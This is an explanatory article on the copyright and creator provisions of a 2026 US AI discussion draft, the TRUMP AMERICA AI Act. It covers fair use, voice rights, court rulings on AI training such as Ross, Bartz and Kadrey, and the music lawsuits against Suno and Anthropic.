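# Copyright and creator protections in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft

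## The draft and the law it would change

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States federal law on artificial intelligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released the text on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft, which is a bill that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing it. "TRUMP AMERICA AI" stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across ...". The 291-page text has seventeen parts, called titles. Most deal with matters such as chatbot safety, children's use of social media, the liability of websites for what their users post, and electricity prices near data centers. Titles XII to XV deal with creators (songwriters, performers, authors and artists) and the companies that own rights in their work.

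Title XII would give every person a federal right over realistic computer-generated imitations of their voice or appearance. Title XIII would let copyright owners demand records of the works a developer used to train an AI model. Title XIV would require consent before anyone trains AI commercially on works that carry a machine-readable label of origin. Title XV would declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use, the US copyright rule that permits some uses without the owner's consent. Federal courts have not settled whether such training is fair use under current law, as Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*.

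### From executive order to discussion draft

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order mainly targeted state AI laws. Trump told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge them in court, and told two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal policy that would displace conflicting state laws. For creators, the order states only that the national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected". Trump did not specify whether a developer who trains on a song without a license fails to respect its copyright.

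Blackburn published a section-by-section outline of her bill eight days later. In the accompanying release, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2025), she presented it as a way to write the order into law as "one federal rulebook" and said she looked forward to introducing it in the new year. In March she released the full text as a discussion draft. At a Senate hearing that day, she said the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this" as a starting point, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). A White House spokesperson did not directly address the proposal. The president's name in the title is therefore weak evidence that he supports the contents, and two days after the draft's release the White House took the opposite view of AI training in its own framework.

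The draft also only partly matches the order. Trump wanted a federal law that would override state AI rules. Section 1701 of the draft would leave in place any "generally applicable" law, including one that may address AI, although some titles would override particular state laws.

Blackburn sorts the bill's contents under "4 Cs" (children, creators, conservatives and communities), a political grouping with no legal effect. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026) lists the chatbot and social media rules under children. Under conservatives, it lists audits of AI systems for political bias and a rule that federal agencies buy only ideologically neutral language models. Under communities, it lists the data center provisions and reports on jobs lost to AI.

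Much of the draft's section on creators comes from older bills with sponsors in both parties. Title XII incorporates the NO FAKES Act, which Roll Call credits to Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, and Title XIII incorporates the TRAIN Act of Senator Peter Welch of Vermont. The law firm Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, found both bills in the draft nearly word for word. Title XIV is the COPIED Act, proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington. All three senators are Democrats. Neither Roll Call nor Manatt names an earlier bill as the source of Title XV, the most contested of the four titles.

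The text is a discussion draft, so it has no bill number or committee, and nobody has voted on it. Its first page carries the standard wording that Mrs. Blackburn "introduced the following bill", but the number, date and committee are blank. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, said the usual next steps for such a draft are to collect comments from agencies and companies and look for cosponsors, and it expected a long negotiation. Manatt thought the draft unlikely to advance in its current form but useful as a guide to narrower bills. On 22 April, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, listed the draft's supporters, including music and copyright organizations, and still called it a discussion draft. Giella also called it that on 26 November. By then Blackburn had won the election for governor of Tennessee, and she takes office in January, as Skinner (2026) reported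 in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*. The Congress for which she wrote the draft also ends in January, so any later version will need another Senate sponsor.

### What changed for creators between December and March

The December outline and the March text share an aim but differ considerably in method. The outline, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, would have given individuals a new right to sue companies that trained AI on their data without explicit consent. That data included copyrighted works, biometrics, location and browsing history. Plaintiffs could have sought statutory damages, which are set by law and require no proof of loss, and companies could not have forced the claims into arbitration. Titles XII to XV of the March text contain none of these provisions. They contain the fair use amendment instead, which helps copyright owners but not people whose browsing history was used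 to train a model.

The disclosure requirements also changed. The outline would have required AI developers, operators and distributors to publish records of the data they used, with monthly updates for systems that continually take in new content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would have fined violators. Title XIII does not require a public record. Instead, a copyright owner who believes that a developer used a particular work must ask a court clerk for a subpoena, and can ask only about their own works. The difference is considerable for a songwriter who does not know which of several dozen developers to ask, though it may be small for a large music publisher.

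Blackburn also dropped a plan for collective licensing. It would have let copyright owners jointly license works for AI use without automatic antitrust liability, with rates set by arbitration. The plan was the only part of the outline that covered how a developer might get permission from thousands of owners at once, and the March text does not replace it.

The provision on voice and likeness stayed, with two changes. The outline described liability for people who "produce" an unauthorized replica. Title XII would instead make people liable for making one available to the public, so someone who clones a singer's voice and keeps the file at home would not break the rule. Title XII would also leave in place state laws on replicas that were in force the day before enactment, which the outline would have "largely" displaced. The rule that unauthorized AI-generated derivative works infringe copyright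 also stayed. A derivative work is one based on an earlier work, such as a translation or a film of a book. The subpoena and the origin labels were new in March.

### Copyright in a recorded song

When a singer records a Nashville songwriter's country song for a record label, the recorded song contains two works under US law. One is the musical composition, meaning the melody and lyrics, which the songwriter owns at first but often transfers to a music publisher. The other is the sound recording, meaning the particular performance captured in the studio, which the label commonly owns, so the singer may own neither work.

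Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy the work, prepare derivative works from it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly, or to permit others to do so. Owners of sound recordings have a narrower set of rights. They control public performance only by digital audio transmission, such as streaming, which is why an ordinary American radio station pays for the composition but not the recording. Copying the audio file of the country song involves both copyrights, while playing the song live in a bar involves only the copyright in the composition.

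Fair use, in section 107, is a defense. It comes into play once an owner has shown that somebody exercised one of the exclusive rights without permission, and the user then has to justify what they did. Courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones;
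3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors case by case, and no single factor is decisive. In the leading example, the Nashville publisher Acuff-Rose Music sued the rap group 2 Live Crew over a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court held in 1994 that selling the parody did not rule out fair use. It asked whether the new work added a new purpose or meaning, which courts call being transformative, and sent the case back to examine more closely how much of the music the group had taken and the harm to the market.

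An AI developer that trained a model on the country song would rely on the first factor, arguing that the model learns patterns from the recording and does not offer it to listeners. The label would point to the second and third factors, since the song is a creative work and the developer copied all of it, and above all to the fourth, since the model may generate songs that compete with it. Title XV would replace this weighing with a fixed rule for unauthorized training.

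### Why the singer's voice falls outside copyright

Copyright protects original works fixed in a lasting form, such as paper or a sound file. A recording fixes one performance, but the singer's voice is not itself a work. Section 114 of the copyright statute also limits the right in a sound recording to the actual sounds on it, so another performer with a license for the composition may imitate the recording as closely as they like without infringing the copyright in it.

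Ford's advertising agency relied on this in the 1980s when Bette Midler declined to sing in a car commercial. The agency licensed the composition and hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that copyright did not protect Midler's voice, but it let her sue under California law for the deliberate imitation of a distinctive voice to sell a product. An AI-generated song in our country singer's voice raises the same problem. If the melody and words are new and the file contains no sounds from the old record, the song may infringe no copyright, even though listeners think it is hers.

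The kind of claim Midler won belongs to the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Congress has never passed a general statute on the subject, so state courts and legislatures created their own versions, often from older privacy law. These versions differ on what counts as identity. California's statute covers voice as well as name and likeness, while Tennessee's did not include voice until the ELVIS Act of 2024. Protection lasts 70 years after death in California, 100 in Indiana, and 40 in New York for performers who lived there. Many of these laws were developed for advertising and merchandise, so they may not cover a new song that uses a person's voice as expression and advertises nothing. Title XII would set a national rule for such songs.

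### How training makes copies

A music model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into sound. The weights start out more or less random. Training adjusts them using existing recordings, which the developer copies at several points in the process.

The developer makes the first copy when it downloads the country song, or takes it from a dataset that someone else compiled, and stores it on its own servers. Software then converts the files to a common format, cuts them into short stretches, pairs them with lyrics or descriptions, and typically saves the results, which creates more copies. During training, the computer loads a batch of these stretches into memory, hides part of the sound, and has the model predict what is missing. It compares the prediction with the real recording, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced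 the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times over a whole run. The Copyright Act counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". Lawyers can argue about whether the copies in memory qualify, since they may last only moments, but the stored files leave much less room for argument.

The finished model does not keep the song as an audio file, but models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, especially works that appear many times, and can then reproduce them almost exactly. Whether the weights of such a model are themselves a copy is disputed. If the model generates the song's melody for a user, that output is a copy in addition to those made in training. Title XV's definition of training covers the "ingestion, analysis, embedding, or computational processing" of works to develop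 a model's capabilities, which is broad enough to include the whole process up to the finished weights.

### The four titles at a glance

The text of the draft is a better guide than the March summary by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The summary omits Title XV's rules on AI output and mentions only government enforcement of Title XIV, although section 1406 also lets owners sue. Most of the act would take effect 180 days after enactment, but the subpoena would be available immediately, and toolmakers would have two years before they had to offer origin labels.

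| Title | What it would do | Whom it would bind | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| XII (NO FAKES Act) | Create a property right in voice and likeness against unauthorized digital replicas | People and companies that knowingly make such replicas public; distributors of tools built to imitate specific people; online services, generally after notice | The person imitated or another right holder; a minor's parent or guardian; a recording artist's label, if it has an exclusive contract |
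| XIII (TRAIN Act) | Let copyright owners subpoena records of their own works in training data | Developers of generative AI models, including those who curate the training data | No new lawsuit; owners or their agents request the subpoena, and a developer's refusal creates a rebuttable presumption that it copied the work |
| XIV (COPIED Act) | Make toolmakers offer origin labels, restrict their removal, and require consent for commercial AI use of labeled works | Commercial makers of content tools; large platforms; anyone who removes labels to deceive or knowingly uses labeled works without consent | The FTC; state attorneys general and other authorized state officials; owners of labeled works, over removal or use without consent |
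| XV | Exclude unauthorized AI training from fair use; treat AI output that reproduces or derives from protected works as infringing | AI developers who use copyrighted works, including those who train one model on another's output; the text does not specify who answers for infringing output | No new lawsuit; copyright owners under existing infringement law |

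## How courts treat AI training on copyrighted works

Title XV would settle by statute how the law treats AI training on copyrighted works, which federal judges now decide one lawsuit at a time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress updated in November 2026, cites a survey that found copyright owners had filed more than 150 suits against AI companies in the United States, mostly over training. Three of those suits produced the main rulings on fair use. In each, the judge ruled without a trial, at summary judgment, because the important facts were not in dispute. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and only one of the three cases has led to a ruling by an appeals court.

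### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to look up court decisions. Anyone may copy the decisions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of each decision's points of law. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million decisions. It asked for a license to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

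Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", to train the software to identify passages that answer a question. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, but the finished product did not show headnotes to the lawyers who used it.

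In 2023, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left most of *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* to a jury, but he later changed his mind. Bibas (2025) compared 2,830 headnotes one at a time with the memos and the court decisions, and found that Ross had copied 2,243 of them so plainly that no reasonable jury could disagree.

On fair use, Bibas decided the first factor, the purpose of the use, for Thomson Reuters. He relied on a 2023 Supreme Court case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on another artist's photograph. Under that decision, a commercial use that serves much the same purpose as the original will probably lose on this factor unless the user has another justification for copying. Ross and Westlaw both helped lawyers find court decisions. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in an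 intermediate step, to turn them into numerical data, and it pointed to older cases in which courts let companies copy software to make compatible products. Bibas answered that those companies had to copy the code to reach ideas that copyright does not protect, while Ross could have paid LegalEase to write questions without using the headnotes.

Ross won the second factor because headnotes are less creative than a novel, and the third because it had not shown them to the public. Thomson Reuters won the fourth, the effect on the market, which Bibas considered the most important, because Ross meant its product to replace Westlaw. Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for data to train legal AI, and he required Ross to prove that no such market existed or that its copying would not affect it. Weighing the factors together, he rejected fair use, but he noted that the case did not involve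 generative AI.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel accepted that training on headnotes was arguably a little different from showing them to lawyers, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, but it found the use "minimally transformative, at best". It found that the second fair use factor slightly favored Ross and the fourth favored Thomson Reuters.

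The panel disagreed with Bibas on the third factor. Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that Ross had taken more than it needed because it could have written its questions from the free court decisions. Using the headnotes was quicker, but the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

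Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. The Congressional Research Service thinks it may have limited importance for generative AI because Ross's software retrieved existing passages rather than writing new text. Madigan (2026) took the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The judges asked what the finished product was for and gave little weight to the technical step in between. A record label could apply that reasoning to a model that generates songs for people to listen to. The developer could answer that Ross had ten million free decisions to use, while nobody has a comparable free supply of modern country recordings. The label would reply that the developer should have bought a license.

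Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling on a different ground, merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Unless the full court changes it, the ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. It does not bind the courts hearing the main music cases, which are in California, Massachusetts and New York.

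### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two California rulings from June 2025 did concern generative AI, and in both the developer won on the question of training. In the first, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million digital books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent central library and trained Claude on parts of that library.

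Judge William Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses and ruled that the training was fair use. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, he found the training "quintessentially transformative" under the first factor and thought that copying entire books was reasonably necessary under the third. Under the fourth, he found that Claude did not produce infringing text that would reduce demand for the books. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. Only the second factor favored the authors, because Anthropic had used the books for their expressive qualities.

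The authors also argued that Claude would fill the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching children to write well could produce competing books. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building the pirated library was not. Anthropic had kept the pirated books for any use it might later find, and had trained on only some of them. Alsup doubted that downloading a book from a pirate site could ever be fair use, but he did not need to decide that.

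Anthropic therefore won on training but still faced a class action on behalf of the copyright owners of nearly half a million pirated books. Statutory damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, which put the maximum above $70 billion. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, shared between the copyright owners and their lawyers, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

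The terms the parties proposed in September 2025 provided about $3,000 per book before legal fees and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past conduct but kept any claims over text that Claude generates, and Anthropic got no license for future training. The settlement therefore paid authors for the way Anthropic had obtained their books, and an author whose book it had only bought and scanned had no share.

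### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same court. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from "shadow libraries", online collections of pirated works. Chhabria also found the training "highly transformative". He ruled that the first and third fair use factors favored Meta and the second favored the authors.

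The authors lost the fourth factor for lack of evidence. They argued that Llama could repeat passages from their books, but in tests it produced no more than 50 words from any of them. Chhabria thought they had neglected a stronger argument, now usually called market dilution. A model trained on novels can generate a great many new ones in the same genre. If readers buy those, human novelists sell fewer books, even if none of the generated books copies a sentence from theirs. Chhabria expected the harm to be greater for a typical romance or spy novel than for the work of a famous author. In other cases, he wrote, this kind of harm might weigh "decisively" against fair use. His remarks were dicta, which means they were not needed for the result and are not binding.

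Chhabria and Alsup disagreed openly about this. Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Critics of his theory object that copyright has never protected anyone from competition itself, and that a new country singer, for example, may take listeners from an older one without infringing anything. Supporters answer that an AI company makes its model's competition possible by copying the older singer's recordings, and that the fourth factor covers the effects of that copying. Scholars remain divided. If other judges adopt the theory, much will depend on whether copyright owners can measure their lost sales.

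Unlike Alsup, Chhabria did not analyze the downloading of pirated books as a separate use. Meta had downloaded them to train Llama, so he found the downloads fair as well. Under Alsup's approach, a company that trains lawfully may still owe a great deal of money for how it got the files. Kadrey was not a class action, so the decision covered only the thirteen authors who sued, and other authors may sue Meta with better evidence.

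On 9 May 2025, seven weeks before Chhabria's ruling, the US Copyright Office issued a "prepublication version" of its report on AI training, in which it also argued that market dilution may count against fair use. Lowenstein's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* points out that much of the analysis deals with weaknesses in the usual arguments for fair use. The office still expected some uses to qualify as fair use and others not to, and it did not conclude that training is generally unlawful.

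The office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now, and noted that some developers had trained models entirely on licensed or public domain works. It had reservations about compulsory licenses, under which owners must allow a use in return for a fee, and about rules that would require owners to opt out if they did not want their works used for training. The office said it expected to publish a final version of the report without substantive changes, but in November 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still citing the prepublication version. Judges may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

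### The music cases

Market dilution is easier to picture in music than in books because services such as Suno and Udio generate complete songs, vocals included, from a short written request, and those songs can go straight onto the same streaming services as human recordings. In June 2024, companies belonging to the three largest record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York.

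Some of these claims ended in licensing deals. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Udio agreed to build a new licensed service that would not let users export the songs they made. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has since sued Warner and Universal over the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The dispute matters to singers who do not own the copyright in their recordings, because a deal between their label and an AI company does not by itself guarantee them a payment.

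Sony had not settled with either company by June 2026, and Universal is still suing Suno. In an October 2026 court filing, Suno admitted building its models on millions of recordings and taking audio from YouTube with a downloading program, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno's defenses are fair use and copyright misuse, which applies when an owner uses a copyright against the public interest, typically to stifle competition.

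The labels also accuse Suno of getting around YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier to downloading. Section 1201 of the copyright statute restricts breaking such barriers, but Suno disputes that it covers the cipher. If the labels are right, Suno could be liable for how it obtained the recordings even if training on them was fair use, much as Anthropic had to pay for its pirated books.

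The original case against Suno concerns 560 recordings. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV did not let the labels add tens of thousands more and said they belonged in a parallel case. So in September 2026, Universal and Sony companies filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Suno wants the judge to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the first one. It says his ruling may also settle whether the labels can rely on market dilution.

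Tech Times had expected that ruling in the summer of 2026, but the two sides now have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions Saylor would rule on, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony has also filed a second suit in New York against an AI music company, over thousands of recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the original case. In Europe, where copyright law has no general fair use defense, Suno has already lost to the German music rights society GEMA, as Green (2026) reports in *Humans 1, AI 0*.

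Music publishers have sued over text models. In March 2026, Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs. They object to Anthropic training Claude on the lyrics and to lyrics appearing in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

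Lee's comments in court have been mixed. At a daylong hearing, she seemed open to Anthropic's defense and said AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

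The publishers have a second, $3 billion suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed their claims against the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The Congressional Research Service's November survey includes no American fair-use ruling from the music cases.

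### What is settled and what divides the judges

The judges in the three decided cases all applied the ordinary four-factor test, with these results:

| Factor | Ross, trial court | Ross, appeals court | Bartz, on training | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Against fair use | Against | For | For |
| 2. Nature of the work | For | Slightly for | Against | Against |
| 3. Amount taken | For | Against | For | For |
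| 4. Market effect | Against | Against | For | For, because the authors lacked evidence |
| Outcome | Not fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use |

The first and fourth factors always matched the outcome. The second never did, which fits its reputation as the least important. Much of the difference between Ross and the California cases comes from the products. Ross built a replacement for the service it had copied from, while Claude and Llama have many uses that a novel does not. A company that trains a tool on a competitor's material to replace that competitor will probably lose, and that is now close to settled law in the Third Circuit. Only trial courts have ruled on generative AI, and the two California rulings disagree on market dilution and pirated copies.

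The judges also differ on whether lost license fees count as market harm. A copyright owner can always argue that the developer should have paid for permission and that the missing payment is a harm. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument. Chhabria considered it circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair, so the missing fee cannot be what makes the use unfair. But Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data. The music settlements make his position easier to defend, since Universal and Warner can now point to AI companies that have agreed to pay, although the settlements do not resolve Chhabria's objection.

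Suppose the songwriter and label behind a country song sue a developer today. The developer would have a much stronger case if it had bought the recording than if it had taken it from a pirate site, at least before a judge who shares Alsup's view. The result would also depend on whether the model can reproduce the song, whether its output competes with country music or serves some other purpose, and whether the label can show that sales fell. Two owners with equally good songs could therefore get opposite results against different developers, or even against the same developer if only one owner could afford an economist to measure the harm.

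According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can change the law or let the courts decide more cases. The Trump administration wants to leave the question to the courts, and in September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair-use defense. Court rulings can take years. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross shut down its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The appeals court ruled more than five years after the shutdown.

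## Removing AI training from fair use

Section 1501 of the draft would take AI training out of the four-factor fair use test. It would keep the current text of section 107 as subsection (a) and add a subsection (b). Paragraph (1) of subsection (b) defines "artificial intelligence" and "training", and paragraph (2) contains the exclusion. Paragraphs (3) and (4) cover AI output and models that learn from other models.

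### The wording of the exclusion

The text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office excludes the "unauthorized reproduction, copying, or computational processing of copyrighted works" for the purpose of "training, fine-tuning, developing, or creating artificial intelligence". These uses "shall not constitute fair use under this section". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of works.

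When deciding fair use, a judge would no longer consider how the developer obtained the works, what the finished product does, or whether the owner lost sales. A developer that bought every recording it trained on, and whose model never reproduces any part of them, would have no better claim to fair use than one that took the files from a pirate site.

The draft uses a 2020 federal law's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. This includes song generators, search engines that learn to rank results, and programs that look for tumors in X-rays. The rule applies to both academic and commercial developers. By contrast, Title XIII covers only generative models, and Title XIV's consent rule covers only commercial uses.

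The definition of training is open-ended because it begins with "includes". It lists embedding, which means converting text or sound into numbers that represent its features. The processing must serve to develop or optimize "parameters, weights, or capabilities". Weights are the main kind of parameter, but "capabilities" has no fixed technical meaning. An engineer who copies songs only to test how well a model recognizes them is not training it in the usual sense, but a copyright owner could argue that the tests help develop its capabilities.

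Copies with more than one use are harder to classify. Suppose an archive digitizes old records to preserve them, and a researcher later trains a model on the files. The four fair use factors would still apply to the archive's copies because the archive made them for preservation, but they would not apply to any new copies the researcher made for training.

The phrase "copyrighted works" covers far more than songs and novels, because copyright arises automatically when someone records an original work in some lasting form. Emails, product reviews and holiday photographs can qualify. The phrase doesn't cover material in the public domain, so Ross could still have trained on the court decisions themselves.

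The draft does not define "unauthorized". The word most naturally means without the copyright owner's permission, but permission takes many forms. Courts sometimes infer a license from an owner's conduct. Many websites specify which pages automated programs may copy, and a songwriter whose site admits every such program may have authorized a search engine without thinking about AI. Some authors publish under standard public licenses that allow copying as long as the user credits them, which developers of models trained on millions of works rarely do. Judges would have to decide what counts as permission in each situation, so the clause would not end case-by-case disputes.

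The words "under this section" limit the exclusion to section 107. Other exceptions in the Copyright Act, such as the one in section 108 that lets libraries make certain preservation copies, would still apply.

Two headings include the word "inference", which means running a finished model to get an answer, but the rule itself does not. Subsection (b) is headed "Artificial Intelligence Training, Inference, and Commercial Use", and paragraph (2) is headed "Training and Inference Exclusion". *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists inference among the excluded uses, but the March summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office does not.

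Courts may look at a heading when the text is unclear, but they do not let it override the text. If a chatbot copies a news article to answer a user's question about it, the four fair use factors would probably still govern that copy. For the same reason, the words "commercial use" in the heading would probably not protect a university.

Section 1501 removes a defense but does not change the exclusive rights in section 106. A plaintiff would still have to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the developer copied protected expression. This matters most for "computational processing", which is not one of the exclusive rights. If processing does not hold a work long enough to create a copy under copyright law, it does not infringe the right to make copies, even without a fair use defense.

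The Bloomberg Government commentary *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump's Executive Order* argues that models learn only statistical relationships among words, so they take no protected expression and the question of fair use never arises. Even if that is true of the model's weights, the developer would still have to justify the files it stored before training.

### Four users of one song catalog

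Suppose a Nashville company owns the compositions and recordings of 1,000 country songs and registered them all with the Copyright Office soon after release. Four organizations want to use the songs or their lyrics to build AI systems.

The first is a startup that downloads the recordings without permission and trains a model to generate country songs on request. Today it could argue fair use, and no one can confidently predict how a judge would rule. Section 1501 would remove that defense. If the startup admitted to the copying, as Suno has, the court would mainly have to decide how much it owed.

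The second is a university whose researchers copy the same recordings to train a classifier that labels songs by genre, such as "bluegrass" or "honky-tonk". The university has a strong fair use defense today, because the research is noncommercial and a label doesn't substitute for a song. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, told senators in May 2026 that copying works for research and analysis has a strong case for fair use, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026). Section 1501 would remove the university's defense, because the researchers copied the songs to train AI.

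The university would also lose its protection from statutory damages. Under current law, a court must waive these damages if employees of a nonprofit educational institution copied a work in the reasonable belief that it was fair use. Section 1501 would make it hard to call that belief reasonable. A state university would still have some protection because states are generally immune from copyright suits for damages, but a private one such as Vanderbilt would not.

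The third organization pays the catalog's owner for a license to train on the songs. Its copying is authorized, so it does not need fair use and section 1501 would not affect it directly. It would still have to check what the license covers, because a streaming service's permission to play the songs does not necessarily include permission to train a recommendation system on them.

If a label owned the recordings and a publisher owned the compositions, the licensee would need permission from both. When a song has several writers, permission from one is generally enough, because US law lets a co-owner grant a non-exclusive license without asking the others, who can then claim their share of the money. Section 1501 would probably raise the price of a license, because buyers could no longer threaten to train without paying and argue fair use later.

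The fourth is an email company that trains a spam filter on text from the open web. The text includes the lyrics of all 1,000 songs, because fans have posted them. The filter learns how ordinary writing differs from junk mail and never shows anyone a lyric, so the company has an excellent fair use defense today, which section 1501 would remove. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work, which comes to $750,000 for the catalog. The company would be relying on the owner not finding out or not thinking the case worth bringing.

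The company would apparently need spammers' permission to train the filter on actual spam, because spammers own the copyright in whatever original text they write.

### Models trained before the law takes effect

The clause would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the draft does not specify whether it covers earlier training. When Congress leaves this open, courts presume that a law applies only to the future, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Under that decision, a law operates retroactively if it "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment" (as reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site). Removing a defense that a developer had when it copied a song would seem to meet that test.

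Copyright owners would argue that section 1501, whose title begins with "Clarification", only explains what fair use has always meant. On that reading, unlicensed training was never fair use, and the section does not change the law. Judges accepted a similar argument in a dispute over old songs.

In 1995, in a suit against the rock band ZZ Top, a federal appeals court in California held that selling a record counted as publishing the song on it. Under the old copyright rules, publication could put a song in the public domain if the owner had not met the required formalities. Congress responded in 1997 by declaring that record sales before 1978 did not count as publishing the songs.

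In *Aubrey Mayhew v. Tommy Allsup* (1999), the Sixth Circuit applied the new law to a pending suit, reasoning that the law had to apply retroactively because it dealt only with sales before 1978. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Abkco Music, Inc. v. Stephen Lavere* (2000). It also held that the presumption against retroactivity did not apply when Congress was merely clarifying a law.

Neither reason helps much with section 1501. The clause would have plenty of effect even if it applied only to future training, and the Ninth Circuit has since abandoned its special exception for clarifications. In *Ratha v. Rubicon Resources, LLC* (2026), a human trafficking case, a larger panel of the court's judges applied the ordinary retroactivity test to a "clarifying" amendment. They asked whether Congress had set an explicit retroactive date, and then whether applying the amendment to past events would have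 retroactive effect. Because it would, they then asked whether Congress had clearly intended that effect.

The court concluded that the amendment had clarified existing law, based on four grounds taken together: Congress had called the amendment clarifying, the earlier law was ambiguous, appeals courts had disagreed about its meaning, and Congress had acted swiftly and with immediate effect (ruling reproduced in the Supreme Court's *Rubicon Ratha Appendix*, 2026). Section 1501 is also labeled a clarification, and its supporters could fairly call the present law ambiguous. But only one appeals court has ruled on AI training, so there is no split yet, and the section's 180-day delay means it would not take effect immediately.

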